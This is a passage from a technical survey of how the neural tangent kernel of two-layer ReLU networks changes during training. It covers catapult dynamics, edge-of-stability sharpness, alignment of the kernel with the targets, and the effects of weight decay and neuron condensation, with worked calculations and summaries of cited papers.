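The one-example calculation can include the flips because all neurons that are still active share the same two multipliers. The figures below come from a direct calculation, not a published result. The calculation averages over the initial activations and permanently removes each neuron when its activation becomes negative. Both networks start at λ = 1 and f = 1/3 with η = 3.

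| | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak loss, quadratic model | 4.6 | 440 |
| Peak loss, with flips | 3.0 | 300 |
| Final ηλ, quadratic model | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Final ηλ, with flips | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Active neurons that switch off | 34% | 33% |

About a third of the active neurons switch off at both widths, whereas in lazy training this fraction goes to zero as 1/√m. Losing these neurons lowers the kernel while the loss is still growing, so ηλ drops below 2 sooner than in the quadratic model and the loss peaks at about two thirds of the height it reaches there. The oscillation then has less time to shrink the remaining weights, and the final kernel is larger.

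Flips may be part of the reason ReLU networks can be trained at learning rates above 4/λ(0), but the one-example network is not a good guide at those rates. At η = 6/λ(0), starting from u = 0.01, the same calculation ends with every neuron switched off after four steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same outcome in a one-example network with two hidden layers, but only at learning rates of 12/λ(0) and above. With many examples, the other inputs can still change the weights of a neuron that has switched off on one input. Meltzer and Liu leave convergence between 4/λ(0) and 12/λ(0) as an open problem.

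Their experiment on that range used a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024 and 128 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. For ηλ(0) up to about 4, the sum of squared weights fell during training. Above 4 it increased at times, and at large enough learning rates it ended higher than it began. The share of neurons that were off on a typical input rose with the learning rate, and test performance stayed good. They conjecture that this sparsity makes up for the larger weights. As they raised the learning rate past the threshold, the final value of ηλ_max first dropped well below 2 and then climbed back to 2, so the kernel kept changing after the catapult in those runs.

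### The rise to 2/η at ordinary learning rates

A learning rate that is stable at the start can become too large later. The relevant quantity is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For squared loss this matrix is

Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ + Σ_i e_i H(x_i)

where H(x_i) is the Hessian of the output. The first sum has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix. In the two-layer ReLU network with the standard scaling, H has norm 1/√m, so away from flips the sharpness differs from λ_max by at most Σ_i |e_i|/√m.

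Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training with all examples in every step. In one experiment they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of width 200 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose through almost all of training, which they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling, with short-term ups and downs, and the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 2/η for the rest of training. They call this regime the edge of stability.

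The learning rate seems to limit the sharpness. In another run, the sharpness settled at 200, and reducing the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 made it immediately rise again until it reached the new threshold of 300. The same pattern appeared in several architectures. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training because the loss flattens for confident predictions, but the kernel's largest eigenvalue keeps growing.

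Cohen and colleagues did not know why the sharpness rises. In the one-example ReLU network with fixed patterns, the conservation law gives a reason, because it makes λ grow as the output moves away from zero. In the earlier example with width 100 and a target of 10, any learning rate between 0.89 and 2 is stable at the start and unstable at the solution that gradient flow would find. At width 10,000 with a target of 1, λ hardly rises, and a learning rate that starts out stable almost always stays stable. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' finding that sharpening is weaker in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. But with the mean-field scaling, the kernel grows by the same factor at every width, so a network of any width can reach the edge of stability.

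### The third-order feedback

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the sharpness stops at 2/η. Under a second-order expansion of the loss, gradient descent diverges above that value, so they add the third-order term. The third derivative of the loss, taken twice along the top eigenvector, equals the gradient of the sharpness. Oscillating along that eigenvector therefore pushes the weights towards lower sharpness on both sides of the oscillation.

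Let z be the displacement along the top eigenvector and h = S − 2/η the excess sharpness. One step of gradient descent gives approximately

z′ = −(1 + ηh) z

h′ = h + η(α − βz²/2)

where α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. The equations produce a cycle:

1. While z is small, h rises by ηα per step.
2. Once h is positive, z alternates in sign and grows exponentially.
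3. When z² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. Once h is negative, z shrinks, and the sharpness can rise again.

In continuous time these are predator-prey equations. Both quantities stay bounded, and the sharpness fluctuates by an amount of order √α, up to logarithmic factors. The loss continues to fall in all other directions. Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent approximately follows a constrained path, in which each step is projected back onto the set of weights with sharpness at most 2/η. The derivation assumes that α is positive along this path, that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and that the loss has three continuous derivatives.

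The one-example network allows a check between flips. By the factor (1 − η²e²/m)² above, an oscillation of size |e| around the solution lowers the kernel there by about

(2ηe²/m) (1 − 4y²/(mλ²))

per step when ηλ is near 2. The term ηβz²/2 of Damian and colleagues gives exactly this, if one leaves out of β the part of ∇S that points along the top eigenvector, as their full theorem does. The feedback is of order 1/m, so in a wide network the oscillation has to grow very large before it has any effect. This is the catapult again. The bracket also shows a limit: the kernel at a solution cannot fall below 2|y|/√m. With fixed patterns, no solution is stable if η exceeds √m/|y|.

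With a single example, no α is left once the output reaches the target, so nothing pushes the kernel back up. The runs above therefore end far below the threshold, at ηλ between 0.18 and 0.54. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that two-layer networks and matrix factorisation can converge from a sharpness above 2/η but often end well below it, whereas deep networks end just below it. They constructed a simple loss function for which training also ends just below 2/η, and analysed its dynamics rigorously. In ordinary training, the other examples presumably push the kernel back up, since they are still being fitted while the top direction oscillates.

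### Averaging out the oscillation

One can also describe only the average path, without the individual steps. If the mean squared displacement along the top eigenvector is A, the third-order term adds (A/2)∇S to the average gradient. The sharpness then changes at the rate α − βA/2, so it stays at 2/η if A = 2α/β. The averaged weights follow gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness, and the penalty's coefficient, A/2, adjusts to keep the sharpness at 2/η.

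*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) develops this idea into a method for several optimisers and calls the averaged path a central flow. In its experiments, central flows accurately predicted long training runs. They take so much computation that they are limited to small networks and datasets, and they become less accurate as the learning rate grows. According to the paper, they also may not work well for networks with ReLUs. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* uses a central flow to isolate the effect of the sharpness penalty, which also turns the kernel towards the targets, as the next section describes.

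### Recent work on two-layer networks

Most theoretical progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on linear networks. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold 2/η from a function of two consecutive iterates. Setting the function's gradient with respect to the first iterate to zero gives the gradient descent update. For two-layer linear networks, the construction is the same at every width. Just above the threshold, an oscillation between two points appears and grows continuously from zero. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several competing explanations of the edge of stability, including the self-stabilisation of Damian and colleagues, oscillations of period two, and continuous approximations of the motion at the edge. It also cites phase diagrams in which the learning rate, width and initialisation together determine whether a network catapults, sharpens or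 settles at the edge.

Linear networks have no activation flips, but a rough estimate for the one-example ReLU network shows how flips would change the feedback. A step with residual e moves each activation by about η|e|/√m. By the count used for gradient flow, a fraction of about 0.2η|e|/√m of all neurons switches off in the first such step, and the kernel falls by the same amount. The smooth feedback lowers the kernel by at most 2ηe²/m per step. At width 10,000 with λ = 1, η = 2 and |e| = 1, the flips lower the kernel by 0.004 once, and the smooth feedback lowers it by at most 0.0004 per step. While the oscillation is small, flips therefore restrain the kernel before the smooth feedback does. With one example, the flips stop when the oscillation stops growing, because the neurons within reach have already switched off. With several examples, neurons can switch back on, and this estimate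 is not enough to tell which effect is larger over a long run.

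## How the moving kernel aligns with the target

How a change in the kernel affects training depends on the change's direction as well as its size. In experiments on many architectures, the kernel mostly grows along the vector of targets.

### Measuring alignment

The usual measure is the kernel-target alignment,

A = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖_F)

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, also track the eigenvectors one by one. If u_k is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k, its alignment is p_k = (yᵀu_k)²/‖y‖², the share of the targets that lies along u_k. These shares add up to 1, and they determine the overall measure:

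A = Σ λ_k p_k / √(Σ λ_k²)

The alignment A is 1 when K is a multiple of yyᵀ, the matrix with entries y_i y_j, and 1/√n when K is a multiple of the identity. Doubling K leaves A unchanged. For two inputs at 60 degrees, the limiting kernel has an alignment of 0.94 with equal targets and 0.34 with opposite ones, which is consistent with the network fitting differences more slowly. With a single example, A is always 1, so the one-example network in the earlier sections cannot show a change in alignment.

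### How the targets enter the kernel's change

The kernel entry for inputs i and j changes at the rate −Σ_k e_k K3(i,j,k), where e_k is the residual on training example k and K3 is the three-input kernel. The targets affect this rate through the residuals and through K3, which consists of partial outputs of the network. As training moves the outputs towards the targets, the partial outputs move towards them too.

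The effect is easiest to see when the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the targets are ±1 in equal numbers and the output starts at zero. The outputs then grow in proportion to the targets, f = cy, with c rising from 0 to 1. Earlier, the off-diagonal entries of the output-weight part were found to change at the rate −(e_i f_j + e_j f_i)/(2m). With e = −(1 − c)y this becomes

c(1 − c) y_i y_j / m

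Pairs of inputs with the same target become more similar under the kernel, and pairs with opposite targets become less similar. The output-weight part of the kernel matrix gains a multiple of yyᵀ, which increases it only in the direction y. The hidden-weight part gains about n c(1 − c)/m on its diagonal, which increases it equally in every direction. The two parts grow by the same amount along y.

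If the activation patterns stay fixed, the kernel's eigenvalue λ_y along the targets obeys a version of the one-example conservation law. By direct calculation,

λ_y² − 2(n + 1)c²/m

stays constant, and for n = 1 this is the earlier law. With 100 examples, λ_y starts at 0.84. It ends at 0.85 for width 10,000, at 0.95 for width 1,000 and at 1.65 for width 100. The alignment A starts at 0.045 and ends at 0.045, 0.050 and 0.078 respectively. Even if the growth far exceeded the initial kernel, the eigenvalue along y would only be twice the others, and A would be about 0.2.

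### The theory of Shan and Bordelon

Shan and Bordelon derived the growth of zᵀKz for any unit vector z. In the notation used here, their result is

output-weight part: (1/m) [ Σ_i (y_i − f_i) f_i z_i² + ((y − f)·z)(f·z) ]

hidden-weight part: (1/m) (y − f)·f

The hidden-weight rate does not depend on z, so this part of the kernel grows at the same rate in every direction. Early in training, the output-weight part grows about n/2 times as fast along y as it does on average over all directions. The paper's main text gives half the hidden-weight rate calculated above, but the derivation in its appendix gives the full rate.

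The derivation makes the heuristic assumptions that the inputs are perpendicular, the signs of all w_r·x_i stay fixed, and the outputs agree with the targets on balance, so that yᵀf is positive. If yᵀf were negative, the kernel would at first shrink along y. The derivation also assumes that the neurons active on one input produce about half of the output on any other. This holds at the start of training, when the activation patterns on perpendicular inputs are independent. The paper gives an argument, but no proof, that training disturbs it little when there are many examples.

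The simulations mentioned earlier, which agreed with the theory, used a two-layer ReLU network of width 2,000 on 100 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. This network was far from lazy, because it had no factor 1/√m and its initial weights were small. For inputs of unit length, the conservation law adapted to that scale predicts that λ_y grows about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging because the assumption of fixed signs is less safe in such a network than in a lazy one. However, the equations contain the outputs f(t), so they predict how the kernel moves only for a given course of the outputs.

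A network with several outputs has a separate kernel for each output. Shan and Bordelon trained a two-layer ReLU network with ten outputs on a mixture of ten narrow Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres. The hidden-weight part of each output's kernel grew about twice as fast along its own class's targets as along those of the other classes, because only half of the neurons active on one cluster are active on another. Shan and Bordelon call this effect kernel specialisation. It does not occur in linear networks, where every neuron is always active.

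Their explanation of what alignment does for training uses a simpler model. The kernel is K = ΨᵀΨ for a matrix of features Ψ. At every step, the features also move down the gradient of the loss that the next step would reach, at a rate γ. The matrix K + γeeᵀ is then constant, so a model that starts at zero output ends with the kernel

K(0) + γyyᵀ

and its loss falls at least as fast as under the initial kernel. In a wide two-layer ReLU network on nearly perpendicular inputs, the output-weight part changes in the same way, with γ ≈ 0.6/m by the estimate above.

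A ReLU network with 500 neurons per hidden layer, trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, learned faster than gradient descent with the network's initial kernel. It was still faster after Shan and Bordelon scaled the initial kernel up to the size of the final one, so the kernel's growth in size alone does not explain the faster fitting.

### Alignment before the loss falls

When the initial weights are small, the kernel can align with the targets while the loss has hardly changed. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They derived it for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = a·Wx, where W is the matrix of hidden weights and σ sets the size of the initial weights. The target is s β·x, where β is a unit vector and s is the signal strength. The data are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in all directions.

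At first the output is so small that the residual is practically −y. The weights then obey

da/dt = sWβ and dW/dt = s aβᵀ

so their components along β grow exponentially and the others stay where they are. After a time of about 1/s, the components along β dominate and the kernel is proportional to x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′). The output becomes comparable to the target only after about (1/s) log(s/σ²). For s = 1, this is 4.6 when σ = 0.1 and 9.2 when σ = 0.01, whereas the turning takes a time of about 1 in both cases. From then on the kernel only grows in size.

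The final function is therefore close to kernel regression with the final kernel, although the kernel changed greatly during training. If there are no more examples than input dimensions, the final kernel matrix has an eigenvalue along y twice as large as the others. The estimate above for ReLU networks gives the same ratio when growth is large.

For ReLU networks the evidence is experimental. In a two-layer network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones, the alignment settled at a time of about 50, but the loss and the kernel's size did not begin to change until about 300. Regression with the final kernel predicted the network's test outputs well, unlike regression with the initial kernel. Atanasov and colleagues also give a scaling argument that when a ReLU network's initial weights are small, its gradients change much faster, relative to their size, than the loss does.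 This faster change is necessary for silent alignment, but it does not guarantee that the gradients have finished changing direction when the loss starts to fall.

When the inputs are not whitened, the hidden weights of the linear network first turn towards Σβ, where Σ is the input covariance, because directions with more variance produce larger gradients. Fitting the data requires β, so the weights must turn again while the loss is falling. In two-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel predicted the trained network less accurately when the images were less whitened. Even on the original images, it did much better than the initial kernel.

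### Larger learning rates and stronger alignment

Jiang and colleagues found that the learning rate affects the kernel's alignment with the target as well as its size. When they trained networks with squared loss from the same initialisation to about the same training loss, larger learning rates gave a higher final alignment, and more of the target lay along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This held for a fully connected network with the smooth GeLU activation, a vision transformer and two convolutional networks on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and for a small language model on film reviews. It also held in the fully connected network when each step used a random batch of 256 or 1,024 examples.

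A increased mostly while the sharpness was falling, after the sharpness had risen past the threshold 2/η described in the previous section. The table sums the changes in A reported for successive periods of each run.

| Network | Change in A while sharpness fell | Change in A while sharpness rose |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | +0.057 in 12 steps | −0.015 in 36 steps |
| Vision transformer | +0.021 in 55 steps | −0.010 in 240 steps |
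| VGG-11 | +0.127 in 9 steps | +0.016 in 27 steps |

To test whether falling sharpness causes the alignment or only correlates with it, Jiang and colleagues followed the central flow, the averaged path described in the previous section. When they switched at several points to plain gradient flow, which lacks the sharpness penalty, the alignment stayed lower than along the central flow.

What they prove concerns two-layer linear networks. They assume that early in training all hidden neurons become multiples of one another. With X for the matrix of inputs, the outputs and the kernel are then

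f = cv and K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ

where c is the length of the output-weight vector and v is the pattern of activations over the examples. The sharpness is close to c² times the largest eigenvalue μ of XᵀX. When it is above the threshold and falling, c² decreases. The theorem shows that ‖v‖² increases in the same steps, provided that the oscillation is large enough. The increase comes from a term in η² that gradient flow lacks. Over the whole period in which the sharpness falls, the ratio ‖v‖²/c² rises, and at both ends v points almost exactly along y. The kernel thus puts more weight on yyᵀ relative to XᵀX. A further lemma shows which eigenvector then lies closest to the targets, and as the ratio rises it is one with a larger eigenvalue.

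Once the network has nearly fitted the data, cv ≈ y, so ‖v‖²/c² ≈ ‖y‖²/c⁴, and a 10 per cent fall in c² raises the ratio by about 23 per cent. If training ends with the sharpness near 2/η, then c² ≈ 2/(ημ) and the ratio is about η²μ²‖y‖²/4, so doubling the learning rate would quadruple it.

The proof requires the data to have a few dominant directions and a nearly flat remainder. It also requires that only the largest eigenvalue cross the threshold, and that the error has already fallen substantially by then. It assumes without proof that the loss after the spike is no higher than before it.

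For two-layer ReLU networks there are only observations. As noted earlier, the output-weight part of the kernel came close to rank 2 within five steps, whereas in a linear network it would have rank 1. A likely reason is that the target was linear. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards β and those with negative ones towards −β, and the two groups are active on opposite halves of the data. Jiang and colleagues replaced the earlier ratio with the sum of the two largest eigenvalues of the output-weight part, divided by the largest eigenvalue of the hidden-weight part. At a large learning rate, this new ratio and the alignment both jumped while the sharpness was falling.

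### The spectrum when width, data and dimension grow together

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) studied all eigenvalues at once rather than single directions. They considered the limit where the width, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. They trained a two-layer network with a rescaled tanh activation, 1,500 neurons, 2,000 examples and 1,000 input dimensions, and compared it with the linearised network. The target was a smooth function of one direction β, plus a small quadratic term and noise.

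| Training | Learning rate | Eigenvalues after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | bulk unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | bulk unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Linearised network | – | fixed kernel | 0.319 |

The learning rates apply to the loss averaged over the examples, so they correspond to much smaller values of η in the convention used here.

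With small steps, the eigenvalues kept their distribution. Wang and colleagues proved this for networks in which only the hidden weights train, the activation is smooth and the width is a large enough multiple of the input dimension. Under these conditions, the Frobenius norm of the kernel's change stays below a constant R throughout training. The squared changes of the n eigenvalues therefore add up to at most R², so the typical change shrinks to zero as n grows. A single eigenvalue can still move, so the theorem does not rule out an outlier or show that the network predicts like its initial kernel. In their experiment, the networks trained with small steps did worse than the linearised network.

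Above a threshold learning rate, the largest eigenvalue separated from the bulk, the top eigenvector of the kernel became strongly aligned with the targets, and the leading direction of the hidden weights became strongly aligned with β. With Adam, many eigenvalues left the bulk and formed a heavy tail. When the target depended on five directions, the eigenvectors in the tail of the trained weights aligned with all five better than after gradient descent. A heavy tail alone is no advantage, since starting from heavy-tailed weights also gave trained weights with a heavy tail, but the test error was 1.47.

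### One large step

Even a single step can add a direction that depends on the target. Starting from zero output, gradient descent changes w_r by (η a_r/√m) Σ_i y_i 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0} x_i. A neuron is active on half of all inputs, so for many random inputs the main part of this change is

(η a_r / (2√m)) Σ_i y_i x_i

Every neuron moves along the same vector, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of a_r. If the target has a linear part along β, this vector points roughly towards β once n is well above d.

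The step must be very large to change the activations substantially. With m = n = d = 1,000 and targets of order 1, a rough calculation suggests that w_r·x changes by about its own size when the step size η is about 60. The stability limit 2/λ_max is about 0.01, so a second step of this size would make training diverge.

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) analyses one gradient step on the hidden weights in the proportional limit. According to Wang and colleagues, it shows that a large enough step takes the network out of the kernel regime, and that the leading direction of the hidden weights aligns with the target once the learning rate passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues observed a similar transition after training both layers to convergence. They also cite a 2022 proof by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi that a particular form of gradient training can learn polynomials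 that depend on only a few directions of the input.

One gradient step does little to align the kernel with a target that has no linear part, such as |β·x|, because Σ_i y_i x_i averages to zero. The next term in the expansion of the neuron's activity then gives the leading contribution to its update, which is proportional to Σ_i y_i (w_r·x_i) x_i. This contribution turns neurons towards directions in which the target curves strongly, but if the target curves equally in all directions, it favours none.

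### What the alignment is worth for prediction

Alignment on the training set is not evidence of better predictions on new data. In Shan and Bordelon's test, the kernel aligned even with random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. Jiang and colleagues cite a bound on the test error, proved by Arora and colleagues in 2019, that is proportional to √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) and shrinks as more of y lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. But that bound uses the limiting kernel, which does not depend on the labels. A kernel that has already adapted to the labels can lower the expression without improving predictions on new data. In the example above with 100 random labels and width 100, yᵀK⁻¹y falls by half.

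Whether kernel change helps depends on the target. Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, proved that it can help more than any fixed kernel could. Their target is

f*(x) = Σ_i b_i |v_i·x|

with d perpendicular unit vectors v_i, positive weights b_i of order 1/d that add up to 1, and Gaussian inputs. The network is a two-layer ReLU network in the mean-field scaling, with each output weight tied to the length of its hidden vector. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, except that a neuron stops moving once it exceeds a certain length. With polynomially many neurons and examples, the expected squared error on new inputs is at most of order 1/d^(1+Q), where Q is a small positive constant. For any fixed kernel with polynomially many examples, there is a target of this type on which the error is at least of order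 1/d.

If all b_i are 1/d, the variance of the target is about 0.36/d, which is the error of always predicting the mean. A fixed kernel thus leaves a constant fraction of the variance unexplained for any number of examples polynomial in d, while the trained network leaves a fraction that goes to zero. However, the theorem requires Q below 1/100, so at d = 1,000,000 the guaranteed advantage d^Q is less than 1.15, ignoring constants. The actual advantage may be much larger.

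The proof also explains the network's advantage by expanding the error in polynomials of increasing degree, which gives a sum of separate fitting problems. Gradient descent first fits the overall size and the second moments of the neurons. These do not identify the v_i when the b_i are equal, because the curvature of the target is then the same in every direction. After a long plateau, gradient descent fits the terms of degree four and higher, which determine the directions uniquely. Li and colleagues observed the same two stages in simulations.

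On smooth targets without special directions, kernel change can make predictions worse. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, studied random target functions on the unit sphere in d dimensions, learned by two-layer ReLU networks. They compared the limiting kernel with the mean-field solution that fits the data with the smallest total weight. In both cases the test error falls as a power of the number of examples. For very smooth targets, the exponents are

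- fixed kernel: 2 + 2/(d − 1)
- feature learning: 1 + 3/(d − 1)

At d = 10, ten times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of about 170 with the fixed kernel and about 20 with feature learning. For rough targets, the error decreases with the same exponent in both cases. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but numerical experiments support it.

Feature learning can generalize better or worse than the limiting kernel because its solution is sparse. It uses at most about n distinct neurons, each of which adds a kink to the function, while the limiting kernel averages over infinitely many neurons and makes smoother predictions. Sparsity helps if the target varies along only a few directions and hurts if it varies gently along all of them. Petrini and colleagues argue that image classes fall into the second case, because small smooth deformations of an image rarely change its class.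 On benchmark image datasets, fully connected networks that learned features had larger test errors than the limiting kernel.

In the MNIST experiment of Woodworth and colleagues, described earlier, test error was instead lower in the rich regime than in the lazy one. Woodworth and colleagues compared single networks, whereas Petrini and colleagues averaged the feature-learning networks over initialisations and computed the limiting kernel exactly. Averaging removes the initial noise that a lazy network retains, so the two comparisons measure different things.

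When targets are drawn from a Gaussian process, no method can beat regression with that process's kernel on average. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, drew targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the limiting kernel of a two-layer network. Regression with that kernel had a root-mean-square error of 0.063, and a trained ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons had 0.207. They conclude that the equivalence between wide networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice. They did not measure the kernel during training, so the experiment cannot show whether kernel change caused the network's higher error. Another possible cause is that 3,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.002 were too few for the network to fit the parts of the target it learns slowly.

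## What happens to the kernel after the data are fitted

With squared loss and no regularisation, the kernel stops changing once the network fits its training data exactly. Every weight moves at a speed proportional to the residuals, so when all residuals are zero, no weight moves and no neuron flips. This holds for rich training as well as for lazy training. When only the hidden weights train and training is lazy, the earlier bound on a neuron's movement also limits what is still to come. Starting the clock at time t instead of 0 gives

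2√n ‖e(t)‖/(√m λ0)

as the largest distance any neuron can still travel. Once the residual has shrunk to 1 per cent of its initial length, only 1 per cent of the original bound is left.

The kernel can keep changing even when the loss is low. A residual component along a kernel eigenvector with a very small eigenvalue may add little to the loss but still keep the weights moving for a long time. With weight decay or cross-entropy loss, the weights keep moving even at a perfect fit, because the gradient of the training objective does not vanish there.

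### Weight decay shrinks the kernel

Weight decay adds c/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, so each weight also shrinks at the rate c. The output scales as the square of the weights, so the decay alone makes it shrink at the rate 2c. The residual equation becomes

de/dt = −K e − 2c f = −(K + 2cI) e − 2c y

If K changes slowly, the residual settles near −2c(K + 2cI)⁻¹y instead of zero. Xu and colleagues write this as −c(K + cI)⁻¹y, because their loss is the mean squared error without the factor ½.

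For one training example with fixed activation patterns, the two equations are now

df/dt = −λe − 2cf

dλ/dt = −4ef/m − 2cλ

By direct calculation, the quantity λ² − 4f²/m, which used to be constant, decays as exp(−4ct). The kernel therefore ends at 2|f|/√m, the lowest value possible for that output. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a final output of size |y| − c√m. If c√m exceeds |y|, the output and the kernel both decay to zero. Neurons that switch off during training do not change the final output or kernel, as long as some stay active. The table uses c = 0.002 and a target of 1, with λ = 1 at the start.

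| Width | Final output | Final kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.196 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is an example of a general result from *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020), which derives the infinite-width limit at fixed c, assuming Dyer and Gur-Ari's rule for powers of the width. For a two-layer ReLU network the kernel is then exp(−2ct) K(0), so its eigenvalues all shrink by the same factor and its eigenvectors stay fixed. An output component whose eigenvalue is well above c first approaches its target, as in a linear model, then decays to zero at a time of order 1/c. A linear model with weight decay does not have this later decay, because its kernel is constant.

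Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari tested this prediction on a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, with c = 0.002 and 200 MNIST digits labelled odd or even. The training loss matched the prediction until after it had reached its minimum. Later the predicted output decayed to zero but the network's output did not, which they attribute to finite width. The one-example formula is consistent with this explanation. At that width c√m is 0.63, so even a single example with target 1 would keep the output from vanishing.

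*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same collapse in infinitely wide lazy networks and a way to avoid it. With the output scale 1/(γ₀m) and a large enough γ₀, the kernel and the output settle at non-zero values even at infinite width. The one-example network shows why, since its final output is |y| − c/γ₀ at every width if one multiplies the data gradient by γ₀²m to keep the training time independent of width. In ReLU networks of width 1,000, a larger γ₀ also aligned the final kernel better with the targets.

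Weight decay also limits how long training can stay lazy. The earlier condition was that |y| be far below Y, which is proportional to the squared size of the weights. While the decay dominates, Y shrinks as exp(−2ct), so it reaches |y| after a time of about

log(Y/|y|)/(2c)

For the standard network of width 10,000 with c = 0.002 and a target of 1, that is t ≈ 980, while fitting the example takes only t ≈ 5.

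### Neurons gather in a few directions

Xu and colleagues studied this transition in a two-layer ReLU network with scalar inputs and a bias in each neuron. The network starts in the lazy regime, with weights of size m^(−γ), where 1/4 ≤ γ < 1/2.

Their first theorem assumes only that the inputs are distinct and that c stays fixed as the width grows. It includes the earlier bound, that fitting changes the kernel by only a vanishing fraction, and shows that by the end of fitting the residual is near its settled value, which is of order c/m^(1−2γ).

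This small residual determines where the neurons turn. For a direction u in the plane of input weight and bias, let q(u) be the average over the examples of e_i times the activation of a neuron with unit weight vector u. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards minima of q, where more activation would reduce the error fastest, and neurons with negative output weights turn towards maxima. Over each range of directions that activates the same examples, q is a sinusoid, so with n examples it has at most 4n strict extrema, apart from degenerate cases. Weight decay shrinks the neurons' weights and so shrinks the kernel by a factor of exp(−2ct). The settled residual −cK⁻¹y and q therefore both grow by a factor of exp(2ct), which strengthens the pull on the neurons' directions.

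The theorem for this second stage covers a period of order 1/c and has stronger assumptions:

- No neuron crosses an activation boundary.
- The data's pull on each neuron is small compared with the decay.
- The kernel's eigenvalues are within a constant factor of one another and much larger than c.
- For every neuron active on some input, the ratio of |a_r| to the length of its hidden vector lies between 1/B and B, for a constant B.

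The last assumption is hard to satisfy with random initialization. A direct calculation shows that about one neuron in B starts with a ratio below 1/B, so for any fixed B, some neurons in a wide enough network violate the assumption. These neurons contribute little to the output, so a weaker assumption about the average neuron might be enough.

The growth of q stops when the data's pull balances the decay. If a neuron's output weight and hidden vector have equal magnitudes, this happens where q = −c/2 (or c/2 if the output weight is negative). The final two theorems assume that the two magnitudes are exactly equal for every surviving neuron and that no neuron crosses a boundary after some time. As the neurons' sizes stabilise, the extrema of q slow down. If a minimum moves slowly enough, the angular spread of the positive neurons near it shrinks exponentially, which Xu and colleagues call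 neuron condensation. The rate is at least twice the depth of the minimum, times a factor that is close to 1 for a narrow group. At a depth of c/2 the rate is about c, so condensation takes several multiples of 1/c.

The balance assumption becomes more accurate with time, because weight decay makes the difference a_r² − ‖w_r‖² (with the bias included in w_r) shrink in exact proportion to exp(−2ct). Without decay, this difference stays constant.

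In their main experiment, they trained 200 neurons on four points of a function with two kinks, with γ = 0.4, c = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, for 80,000 full-batch steps. The inputs were −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the targets were 2/15, 0, 0 and 2/15. The last column of the table follows from the exponential law.

| Epoch | Time t | State of the network | Remaining share of a_r² − ‖w_r‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
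| 447 | 45 | loss at its minimum, directions scattered | 91% |
| 16,000 | 1,600 | neuron sizes nearly stable, directions still spread out | 4% |
| 80,000 | 8,000 | neurons in tight groups | 0.00001% |

The kernel's eigenvalues changed little during fitting, then fell and levelled off above c. For this network Y is about 1.4, so the formula log(Y/|y|)/(2c) gives t ≈ 1,200, or 12,000 epochs. The neuron sizes stabilised close to that epoch, although the formula is only approximate for four examples. Test error also fell long after the network had fitted the four points.

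Without weight decay, a network with the same initialization fitted the points quickly, but its neurons never condensed. With a much smaller initialization (γ = 1) and no decay, the neurons formed two dominant groups, as they did with weight decay, but the network fitted the points more slowly. On functions with three kinks, the neurons condensed into more directions than the target has. The theory does not predict that the two sets of directions match, since q depends on the training points and not on the function that generated them.

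### Cross-entropy keeps pushing

With cross-entropy loss, the weights keep moving after the network classifies every example correctly. For labels of ±1, cross-entropy is the logistic loss introduced earlier, whose slope in f has size 1/(1 + exp(y f)). The slope is small for a confident correct answer but never zero, so increasing y f always lowers the loss further.

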